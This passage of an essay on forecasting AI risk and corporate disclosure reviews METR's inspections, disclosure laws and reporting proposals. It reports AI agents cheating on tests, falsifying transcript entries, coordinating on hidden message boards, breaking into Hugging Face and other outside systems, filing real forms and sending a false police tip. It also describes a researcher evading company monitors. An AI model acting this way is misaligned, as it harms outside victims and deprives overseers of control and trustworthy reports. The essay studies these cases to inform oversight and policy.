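Outsiders would have far less evidence about the 0.22% than about the original 0.6%. Researchers could no longer open an account and try to break the model's safeguards, customers could not complain when it lied about its work or exceeded its instructions, and there might be no system card. Under one proposal in Mills's article, companies would keep their strongest models in-house but sell products built with them for fields such as science and mathematics. Outsiders could test those products, but good behaviour in a narrow product would be weak evidence of what the model did with wider access inside the company.

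A forecaster who judges AI by public models would also fall further behind if companies stopped releasing their best ones. If public models trail internal ones by two months, tests of them are only slightly out of date. Once the best models were withheld, those tests would become more outdated every month, and the forecaster could mistake the lack of alarming new releases for a sign that the risk has stopped growing.

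## METR's inspections and the 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Outsiders can still learn about a model that a company never releases if the company lets someone in to examine it. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, assess their most capable internal models. The assessment covered the models as they stood between 16 February and 16 March, and METR published its conclusions on 19 May. Less than eight weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which gave forecasters an unusually early chance to check an informed outside assessment against events.

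### Means, motive and opportunity

METR wanted to know whether agents inside a company could start a "rogue deployment". Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines this as a set of agents that run by themselves without any human knowing or agreeing. For example, copies of a model might secretly use the company's computers for work nobody assigned.

The companies let METR read their models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. They also told METR how they used AI internally, how they monitored it and how fast it was improving. METR sorted the evidence into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they would try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let them succeed). Opportunity depends on the company's security as well as on the model, so testing the model alone reveals little about it.

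METR found that agents could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks, provided they could easily check their own progress, but were much worse at strategy, stealth and predicting an opponent (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). In one test, the best models at Anthropic had to sort 16 good plans for defeating the company's monitoring from 16 bad ones, and they did little better than guessing (80,000 Hours, *Landmark new METR report*, 2026). With only 32 plans, a model that scores 50% could have a true accuracy anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. The test therefore shows that the models were not good at this, but it was too small to measure how bad they were.

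Most of the evidence about motive concerned cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at one very hard programming task. METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work, or to look as if they had. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain lasting power. An agent was therefore most likely to start a rogue deployment for a mundane reason, such as taking extra computing power to complete its assignment.

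On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitors had caught many harmful actions but varied in quality, and that an agent could disable or fool them. The best evidence came from David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile Claude. He got past the existing monitors with modest effort, but he thought a real model would have to take so many risky steps that Anthropic would catch it within days, or weeks at most. Nobody ran a comparable exercise at the other three companies, so METR relied more on what those companies told it about their monitoring.

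METR concluded that agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments", but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially in the coming months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. It attached no probability to "plausibly", and readers can interpret the word very differently, as Sherman Kent found with "serious possibility".

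### The terms of access

Some of METR's earlier agreements had required it to submit reports to the companies for approval. This time, no company could veto the public report. METR sent all four companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, and made minor edits in response.

The companies still had a good deal of control over what METR published. Each received a private report and decided which of its private facts METR could publish. A company could also redact information or have METR present it anonymously. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits that this was subjective. The companies removed a number of interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mark these removals.

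A company could also leave the project without METR telling anyone, as long as it had not yet approved the release of any private information. None of the four named companies left, so this affects what readers can infer about the rest of the industry, not what METR wrote about those four.

Suppose that 40% of AI companies have a serious flaw in their safeguards, and that half of all companies agree to an inspection, whether or not they have the flaw. Once inspectors start finding problems, half of the flawed companies leave, along with 5% of the sound ones.

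| What the public knows about a company | Chance that it has the flaw |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% |
| It completed the inspection | 26% |
| It left partway through | 87% |
| It is missing from the report, for an unknown reason | 49% |

A company's departure would be a strong warning if the inspectors announced it. When companies can leave without an announcement, the public cannot distinguish one that left from one that never took part, so the warning nearly disappears. Anyone who treated the companies in the report as typical would also think that 26% of the industry had the flaw, when the true figure was 40%.

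METR also depends on good working relationships with the companies, and it wrote that this influenced both the silent exit and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so its work gives forecasters little help in judging which of the four has the worst safeguards.

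METR stands by its conclusions. Most of these pressures would make the companies look better than they are, so METR's finding that agents could start small rogue deployments is somewhat easier to trust than its more reassuring finding that the deployments would not last.

### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

The attack arose from a test called ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. Many agents instead found one another, pooled their work and attacked outside systems.

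Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July and announced an AI-powered breach on 16 July, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. OpenAI linked the breach to its own models on 20 July. It disclosed this publicly the next day, writing that the models had been "hyperfocused" on finding the solution to a test and that its security team had discovered the activity internally.

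Pressure for a fuller account grew quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that on 24 July OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no publication date. Later that month, according to Fortune, Hugging Face published 23 pages about the attack, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original post. In one of them, OpenAI disclosed that the models had also used exposed login details for four accounts on other services.

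OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, gives the full chronology. Agents began leaving one another unauthorised messages on 12 May, during training. In late May an OpenAI team noticed some of these messages, along with forbidden internet access. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, and the security staff who repaired the system did not know about the agents' message board. Their repair happened to wipe it, but the tests resumed and the agents had built another board by 8 July.

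OpenAI said in July that its own team had discovered the activity. This was true, but the alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had locked the agents out. OpenAI's July posts also left out the signs that staff saw in May and the fact that agents had gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. A forecaster who relied on those posts would have pictured a brief escape by a couple of models. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had left some matters undisclosed even after the August reports.

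### What METR's August investigation added

OpenAI let two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt, of the safety group Redwood Research, examine the evidence at its offices. One of the METR researchers was Ajeya Cotra, whose proposal on evidence is covered in the next section. They had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. They started with about 285 transcripts of agents' work and ended with about 1,300. Each return visit led them to expand and revise their report substantially, so a two-day inspection would have produced a noticeably worse account.

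METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of these agents ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

The investigators also corrected OpenAI's July explanation that the agents wanted the test's solutions. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the right answer to any exercise. They believed that the automatic scorer would reject an answer obtained by cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the break-in could not have helped them.

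Impossible exercises seem to have driven much of this. The 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that had been solved.

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, and some refused to take part. But of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined. A model that usually refuses gives little protection when hundreds of copies have the same opportunity to misbehave and can act on one another's discoveries.

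At least 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. The investigators saw only small, obvious tests of this technique but could not rule out subtler ones. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that the agents were trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Even so, a forecaster who wants logs that a company cannot secretly edit now also has to ask whether the company's agents can edit them.

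As in the spring, OpenAI could remove private information from the published report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, although the private version had more than 100. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It again admitted to a conflict of interest, since a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators after the next incident.

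The investigators could not question the main model, which OpenAI had also made inaccessible to its own researchers. There were too many transcripts to read, so they had to delegate most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. METR saw no sign that the model had lied, but was not confident that it could detect lying.

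The investigation was limited most by its list of questions. OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had got into its systems, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's repairs would be enough. In the spring scheme's terms, the investigation revealed a lot about means and motive but very little about opportunity.

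Outsiders had mainly OpenAI's own account of opportunity. OpenAI wrote that the monitors that read its models' reasoning had not been running on these tests. It estimated that its August system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be right, but it does not show how well the July system would have done, because by August OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring. On 22 October METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI had used in July to watch its internal agents. By late August, however, OpenAI had begun to require monitoring of the models' reasoning in all tests and reinforcement learning (training by reward) where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

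OpenAI also published a number that forecasters need. The model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some tests when OpenAI gave it the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. If the factor is exactly 100 and a company runs a tenth of its work without this protection, it will have 10.9 times as many such incidents as a company that protects everything (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100), and 92% of them will come from the unprotected tenth. The factor is OpenAI's own figure from a single set of exercises, but even a factor of ten would leave more than half of the incidents in the unprotected tenth.

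### Did the May assessment anticipate July?

METR was almost exactly right about the motive. In May it warned that agents would overstep their limits to complete hard tasks, or to appear to complete them, but said they were not known to seek lasting power. The agents in July had the same narrow aim. They were also as poor at strategy as METR had found, since they spent days attacking Hugging Face to get around a check that did not exist.

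METR's view of the safeguards also proved fairly accurate. It had found that the quality of monitoring was uneven, and 80,000 Hours' account of Rein's work mentions computing jobs that Anthropic's monitoring did not cover. The July failure happened at a different company but involved the same kind of gap.

The cooperation between agents is harder to find in the May assessment. METR's executive summary does not suggest that hundreds of agents in separate tests might find one another and divide up the work. METR later judged that the group had reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. A forecaster who multiplied one agent's abilities by the number of agents would have missed what they gained by cooperating.

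METR's summary also concentrated on what agents might do inside the companies that built them, whereas the best-known victim in July was another business. Rein estimated that Anthropic would catch a rogue model within days or weeks, but at OpenAI agents exchanged forbidden messages on and off for almost ten weeks before the alert of 19 July. This went on so long because staff did not understand the early signs they saw and the tests continued after a correct alert in late June, not because the agents were cunning.

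It is debatable whether METR's main claim came true. OpenAI had started every test run itself, so the agents had permission to run, but not to do what they did. On a strict reading of "rogue deployment", the July attack would not count. On a looser reading it would, but it was larger than the "small" deployments METR had in mind. Anyone who wants to score a forecast like this needs to settle such questions before the event.

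The same ambiguity affects the claim about robustness. The agents did not survive a serious effort to remove them, which fits the May assessment. But many of the attackers' runs ended together early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not discover, and Hugging Face shut out the rest a day later. As with the nuclear false alarms, the cause of the ending matters, and a planned defence may deserve only part of the credit for stopping this attack.

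A careful reader in May should still have expected some serious unauthorised action before the end of the year. With so many test runs, one was likely even if each run was very safe. Suppose that one run in 100,000 leads to a break-in somewhere, and the four companies carry out 200,000 runs in six months. (Anthropic alone later reviewed 141,006.) The expected number of break-ins is then two, and the chance of at least one is 86%. METR's summary included neither the rate nor the number of runs, so readers would have had to guess both.

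Few readers could have been expected to foresee that 700 cooperating agents would attack a well-known company within two months. Someone who gave that a 10% chance would have made a good forecast.

The outcome is encouraging for METR, but it is a loose test. If a reader who trusted the assessment had put the chance of some serious break-in by December at 80%, and a sceptic had put it at 20%, the event is four-to-one evidence for the first reader's forecast over the sceptic's. METR gave no figure, so it can't take credit for either forecast.

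One break-in had already happened when METR published. Anthropic reported in July that the earliest of its three incidents dated from April, after METR's assessment window had closed. So for at least part of May, people were debating whether agents could plausibly do serious things without permission while Anthropic's records already contained unread evidence that one had done so.

### How long failures stay unknown

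Anthropic found those break-ins only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. It began searching on 23 July and had found all three by the next day. The two victims it could reach had not noticed the break-ins.

In July Anthropic blamed the incidents mostly on operations, but in a follow-up on 9 September it identified two recurring alignment problems. Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic also agreed to give METR an initial eight weeks to review the incidents. Both companies' first accounts made the models' behaviour sound less worrying than their later ones, so forecasters should treat a first account as provisional.

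Less serious cases followed a month later. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude running commands on a server through a basic flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and getting around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and judged that the cases it had found had minimal effect.

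In one incident, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip.

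The tip was already in Anthropic's records when the company began its large search five days later. But that search covered cybersecurity tests, and Haiku was doing something else. A company can truthfully announce a large review of its records and still miss an incident from the previous week.

| Failure | When it happened | When the company recognised it | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
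| OpenAI agents' forbidden messages | From 12 May | One team saw signs in late May; the full picture emerged after 19 July | August |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 10–13 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Claude's three break-ins | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| Claude's false police tip | 18 July | By 7 October | By 9 October |

The public heard quickly only about the Hugging Face break-in, which Hugging Face itself detected and announced. The other cases took about three months to become public.

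A forecaster can correct for such delays, much as insurers allow for accidents that nobody has reported yet. Suppose that incidents take three months on average to become public, and that the chance of one still being secret after *t* months is e^(−t/3). After one month 72% are still secret, after three months 37%, and after six months 14%. The public would know about only 37% of the incidents from the past three months. If it knows of two, the best guess is that five or six occurred.

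The three-month average is probably too short, because it includes only incidents that have already come to light. Anthropic's missing filters for contractors went unnoticed for eleven months, and any failure that began in the spring and is still secret in December does not appear in the table. The number of incidents the public hears about also depends on how hard companies look. The cluster of reports in late July arose partly because one company's disclosure prompted another to check its records, so it is poor evidence that agents suddenly became more dangerous that month. The American analysts who counted Iraqi trucks similarly mistook an increase in photographs for an increase in activity.

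## Laws and proposals for disclosure

The public learned of the 2026 break-ins from the companies, the victims, independent researchers and government testers. None of the break-ins became public through a reporting law, although several places already had one, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. These laws make some documents public and restrict others to officials, and a forecaster would usually learn more from the restricted ones.

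### What California publishes and what it keeps

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These larger developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe what they removed and why.

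SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. That threshold is far below the 10% of humanity used in the June 2026 expert survey, so a company's statement under the law isn't directly comparable to the survey's percentages.

The published framework must describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, but the company has to report the results of those assessments only to officials. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it sends a summary of any such assessment to the state's Office of Emergency Services. California's public-records law does not apply to these summaries, and the office does not have to say how many it has received. The public report is due only when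 a company gives outsiders access to a model, so a company that kept its best model for its own staff would not have to publish a report on it.

From January 2027 the office must send the governor and the legislature a yearly report with anonymised totals of "critical safety incidents". The attorney general must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. Outsiders do not yet have either count. The whistleblower count may be more informative, because an employee can report that a company has broken its own framework, while an incident counts only if it meets a very strict definition. The law protects staff who work on these risks if they go to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, but not if they talk to journalists.

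Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) objects that SB 53 produces "disclosure of intentions" rather than verified compliance. That is a little harsh, since the attorney general can sue a company for breaking its framework or for misleading the public about whether it follows it. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a framework, and the law doesn't provide for routine inspections that would uncover violations.

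The state may go further. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency consulted outside experts and recommended on 18 November that California set the safety standards itself, require independent testing from training onwards, widen incident reporting and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. These recommendations are not yet law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, also concluded that the state must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

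### What counts as an incident

California officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold for a mandatory report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, in most cases death or bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer, so it is doubtful that even this category applied.

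OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to extend the law to models in training and testing, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). It proposed that the law cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

In October, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance that defines incidents more broadly, as *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes. They count any significant action that an agent takes without being told to and that compromises the limits its operator set, even if it affects nobody outside the company. The agencies also define near misses and set up channels for sharing them with the government. In one of Hoefer's examples, a Claude model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government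 form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August.

The table applies the three definitions to five events, one of them hypothetical. California has ruled only on the first event, and the other answers are interpretations of the definitions' wording.

| Event | SB 53 | OpenAI's proposal | Federal guidance |
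|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agents leave one another forbidden messages | No | No | Probably |
| Claude files real visa applications | No | No | Probably |
| A spy copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt (invented) | No | No | No, but it is a cybersecurity incident |
| Anthropic's filters stay off for contractors for eleven months | No | No | No |

A stolen model runs without the company's filters, yet California would not require a report of the theft until somebody was injured. The last row is a bigger problem for a forecaster. Each definition requires an act by a model or an intruder, so a safeguard can be off for months without producing a reportable incident. Adding near misses, as GovAI recommends, would help with the second and third rows but probably not with the last, unless the rules also count a missing safeguard.

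### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will add little to what the public can read. It requires the same frameworks and release reports as California's law and defines catastrophic risk the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Its definition of an incident, quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, also includes the conditions about bodily injury and deception that excluded the Hugging Face attack from California's definition.

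Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident to New York, compared with 15 days in California. The shorter deadline makes less difference than it seems to, because companies can take far longer to notice a failure. Anthropic took about ten weeks to detect the false tip that Claude sent to Philadelphia's police, though neither state would have required it to report the tip. The more promising change is a new office inside New York's Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the office's broad powers to make and enforce rules. The office could ask every company for the same figures in the same format.

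AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups Illinois with California and New York as states that rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also requires yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to do so. An auditor could find out whether a filter was running, which a published framework cannot prove. What outsiders learn will depend on what the auditor checks and is allowed to publish. If auditors check only whether a company follows its own framework, a company with a vague framework will pass easily.

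The audits may also never happen. A federal bill from July, the FRONTIER Act, would override the three state laws on transparency, audits and incident reports. *Congress moves at tech pace* warned that if a court struck down the bill's own transparency rules, the override would survive and companies would face no such duties. In a forecast for 2028, the audits are therefore likely at best.

The European Union relies more on confidential reports. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts the Act's reports to regulators with California's public ones. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following its voluntary code of practice, under which they send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report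 on each model. They need to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face incident, according to GovAI. It did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that incidents go unreported partly because it is unclear which ones the reporting duty covers. The regulators' count of incidents is therefore probably too low, and outsiders cannot see it.

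### The unpublished White House framework

Under the White House framework of August 2026, companies can choose to let the government test a model's hacking ability for up to 30 days before release. The Center for AI Safety reported that officials briefed the leading companies privately on 4 August and did not plan to release the details. The next day, the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, announced that it had filed a freedom-of-information request for them.

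A Semafor column pointed out that nobody approves medicines or tests car safety by secret methods. Its writer suspected that the government had barely begun to build a review system, rather than that it was hiding a finished one. In either case, news that a model has been through the review should hardly change a forecast, because outsiders don't know what counts as failing or what the government does when a model fails.

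The government keeps more secret than it needs to. It could withhold its hacking tests and still publish how many models companies submitted, how many it asked them to delay, and whether any company released a model despite such a request.

### Publishing the evidence, or only the forecast

Ajeya Cotra thinks it is too early to talk about "verifying" companies' safety claims, because most of the claims are too vague to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she instead asks companies and outside investigators for far more concrete evidence about loss of control, and says investigators should publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust that an investigator was not lying, but they could draw their own conclusions.

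She expects three benefits. Companies could copy one another's safety methods, which they can rarely discuss privately for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less from faster progress, could join the debate about standards. And readers could tell a thorough investigator from one who was too friendly to the company.

Cotra believes that a careful reader of the Hugging Face report can interpret it about as well as she can. That is true of the evidence in the report, but readers are less able to judge what METR left out. She and her colleagues could publish only 30 direct quotations, an AI model did most of the reading, and METR did not release the instructions it gave that model. An investigator could reduce this problem by publishing a random sample of the transcripts. If a sample of 300 contained no attempt to deceive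 a person, a reader could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the transcripts did. A sample would not help with questions that the company had kept off the investigators' list.

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), Yale economist Jason Abaluck proposes that a government agency or its contractor run several AI forecasting models inside secure computers. The models could read every leading company's code, training runs and research notes, but could send out only probabilities and a sealed explanation for regulators. If the forecast risk crossed a set level, regulators would step in, most naturally by pausing development until the forecast fell.

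Each forecast would need terms as exact as those of a betting contract. In Abaluck's example, the question is whether an AI-assisted biological incident will kill at least a million people by June 2029, on the assumption that OpenAI releases a future GPT-7 without enhanced biological safeguards. The assumption matters because without it, a forecaster who expected regulators to block a dangerous model would report a low risk, and the regulators would then see no reason to block it.

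The idea fits Anthropic's contractor gap, in which staff took eleven months to notice that the filters were off. Software that read the company's settings every day might have detected this quickly.

Showing that the probabilities are right is much harder. Abaluck proposes testing the forecasting models on frequent events, such as release dates and benchmark scores, and adding human superforecasters until the models catch up. He finds that the best models now forecast about as well as the median member of the public. But a good record on frequent events, whether a model's or a superforecaster's, proves little about forecasts of catastrophes. If the true risk were 0.1% a year, it would take about 250 years without a catastrophe for the record to favour that figure over 1% by ten to one.

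Abaluck also leaves the trigger level open. He is sure only about extreme cases, such as a chance of extinction above 10% within a year. He suggests the headline number might be the largest of the separate risks, which could badly understate the total. Five independent risks of 2% each give a 9.6% chance of at least one disaster, but the headline would be 2%.

Companies might hide information from the forecasting models, and he proposes penalties for this, up to criminal charges. The AI systems under review might also hide information, and he doubts anyone can entirely prevent that. To make collusion less likely, he would use forecasting models from different developers, unknown to the companies. Even without collusion, a forecasting model might adopt the point of view of the agents it reviews, as METR's transcript reader did.

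Cotra's approach looks better for loss-of-control risks, where most transcripts would help a criminal little. For biological risks, the evidence itself may be dangerous, so a probability estimated inside the company might be the most that outsiders can safely see.

### Asking companies for a number

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer call for each company to state its residual risk, the risk that remains after all its safeguards, as a probability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, published the essay, but it represents only the three writers' views. They reviewed five companies' frameworks, dating from December 2023 to March 2025, and found that none had a process for assigning any probabilities.

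Their main complaint is that companies treat their lists of foreseeable dangers as complete. A full estimate would include the chances of failing to anticipate a dangerous ability, failing to detect it, and failing to protect against it. With invented figures of 2%, 5% and 3%, the chance of at least one failure is 9.7%, but a company that discussed only its protections would report 3%.

Any such number would be partly a guess, but Collman and his co-authors argue that much of the point of publishing it is to let others criticise it. Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" after it found the contractor gap supports their argument, because an outsider cannot tell whether the estimate rose by a fifth or tenfold.

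A worse problem is that companies have a strong incentive to publish a low estimate. The essay cites NASA as an agency that states its odds of disaster, but NASA managers' estimates were once far too low. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100, according to Richard Feynman's appendix to the official inquiry. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. AI companies should therefore publish the range of estimates among the staff who run the safeguards, alongside the estimate that executives approve.

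### The case for secrecy

The strongest reason for secrecy is that some details help attackers. For example, anyone with a list of the rewordings that get past a biology filter could use them to evade it. SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential on the related grounds that publication could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. The risk of interference ends when the response does, so it justifies delaying publication by weeks or months but not keeping the reports secret permanently.

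Trade secrets are a fair reason to withhold training methods and code, and publishing those would also help careless rivals catch up. These reasons hardly apply to a count of how often a filter was off, because a competitor couldn't use it to build a better model.

Hoefer explains that a company's lawyers may prefer a vague report, because a candid one describes what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, and a plaintiff or prosecutor would want those facts. GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours, which would limit how far the authorities could use an early and honest report against the company that made it. A reckless company might confess just to escape the penalty, so a safe harbour should protect the act of reporting and leave people harmed by the failure free to sue.

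Publicity can also make staff less candid with one another. An engineer who expects to read her words in a newspaper may write that a filter had "reduced coverage" when she means that it was off. American aviation has dealt with this since the 1970s by having pilots report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which, unlike the regulator, cannot punish them. A company could likewise keep its internal discussions private and publish incident totals. It would still be tempted to look for fewer incidents, since that is the easiest way to report fewer.

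### When a design can safely be public

Security engineers have an old answer to the argument that disclosure helps attackers. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch-born linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the system. Only the key has to be secret, and the army can change it. Open designs also tend to improve because many people look for their flaws. Secrecy about a design may mostly hide its weaknesses from the people who could fix them. According to Blair, for example, the defence secretary did not know that the Minuteman launch code was all zeros, although every Minuteman crew did.

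The principle applies well to rules and procedures. A two-person rule or a requirement that a named committee approve each release works just as well when everybody knows about it. A company that says its safeguard would fail if outsiders knew who could switch it off is admitting that the safeguard is weak.

Cryptographers can publish a system's design because its security depends on a secret key. This reasoning fails for filters, which have no key. A filter's weak spots are part of its design, and nobody can change them all quickly. Suppose that one rewording in 1,000 gets a dangerous request through, and that the company bans an account after 20 attempts. An attacker with one account has about a 2% chance of success. With a private copy of the filter, the same attacker could test 10,000 rewordings without being banned and expect to find ten that work.

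Safeguards that depend on surprise are another exception. A company may plant fake passwords to catch a misbehaving agent, or inspect some runs at random, and either method loses its value if the target knows where to expect it. Because AI models learn from text on the internet, a detailed public account of how a monitor works could end up in the training data of the models it is meant to watch. That is a good reason to withhold the monitor's exact instructions, but not to withhold the share of runs during which it was off.

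### Showing more to vetted readers

Tiered disclosure is a compromise in which the public sees totals and conclusions, vetted outsiders see most of the evidence, and a few officials see everything. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* describes a version where developers share safety information with trusted people in government and industry. To keep developers committed to a voluntary scheme, they could be asked to pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith. If governments made the scheme compulsory, they could also protect developers from legal liability.

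California has begun to create a possible middle tier. SB 813, which the governor has signed, sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the verification organisations "super-auditors", able to judge whether a system does better than the legal minimum.

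Under a middle tier, outsiders have to trust the reviewer instead of the company. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's unpublished files contain a serious problem. A tough reviewer would announce a real problem 80% of the time and raise a false alarm 5% of the time. If that reviewer reports nothing wrong, the chance of a problem falls to 8%. If a friendly reviewer with the same false alarm rate would announce only 20% of real problems, a clean report lowers the chance only to 27%. The company should therefore not choose its own reviewer, and the reviewer must be free to say in public that the hidden material changes the conclusion. METR was only partly free to say this in its spring assessment.

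### Facts worth publishing, in order of value

Some facts would help forecasters a great deal while being almost no use to attackers, especially if companies published them as quarterly totals a few weeks late. None of the American laws clearly requires companies to disclose the first of these facts.

1. **The share of use that each safeguard covered.** Companies should give this separately for the public, business customers, contractors, employees and test runs. It comes first because a filter that is off stops nothing, however well it does in tests, and because outsiders have no other way to find out. The figure should count runs or requests and not hours, since a monitor could be on 99% of the time and off for the most dangerous tests. An attacker gains little from learning that a gap existed last spring. A gap that is still open should stay confidential until the company closes it.

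2. **Incidents and near misses, with their denominators.** Six break-ins in 141,006 runs is a rate, while "six break-ins" could describe a careful company or a reckless one. Companies should also say how many runs they searched, how long each failure went unnoticed, and whether their own monitor or an outsider found it. These figures rank second because they miss whatever nobody detected, and because companies can argue about what to count. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its definition of an incident, and found no consensus on the term as of July 2025.

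3. **The number of exceptions granted.** This means how many people may use a model without its usual filters, how much they use it, and who vetted them. A small exempt group can carry more of the risk of misuse than millions of ordinary customers. It ranks below the first two because a good breakdown of the first fact would already reveal part of it, and because it says little about loss of control. Publishing names would give thieves a list of accounts to steal, so companies should publish only totals.

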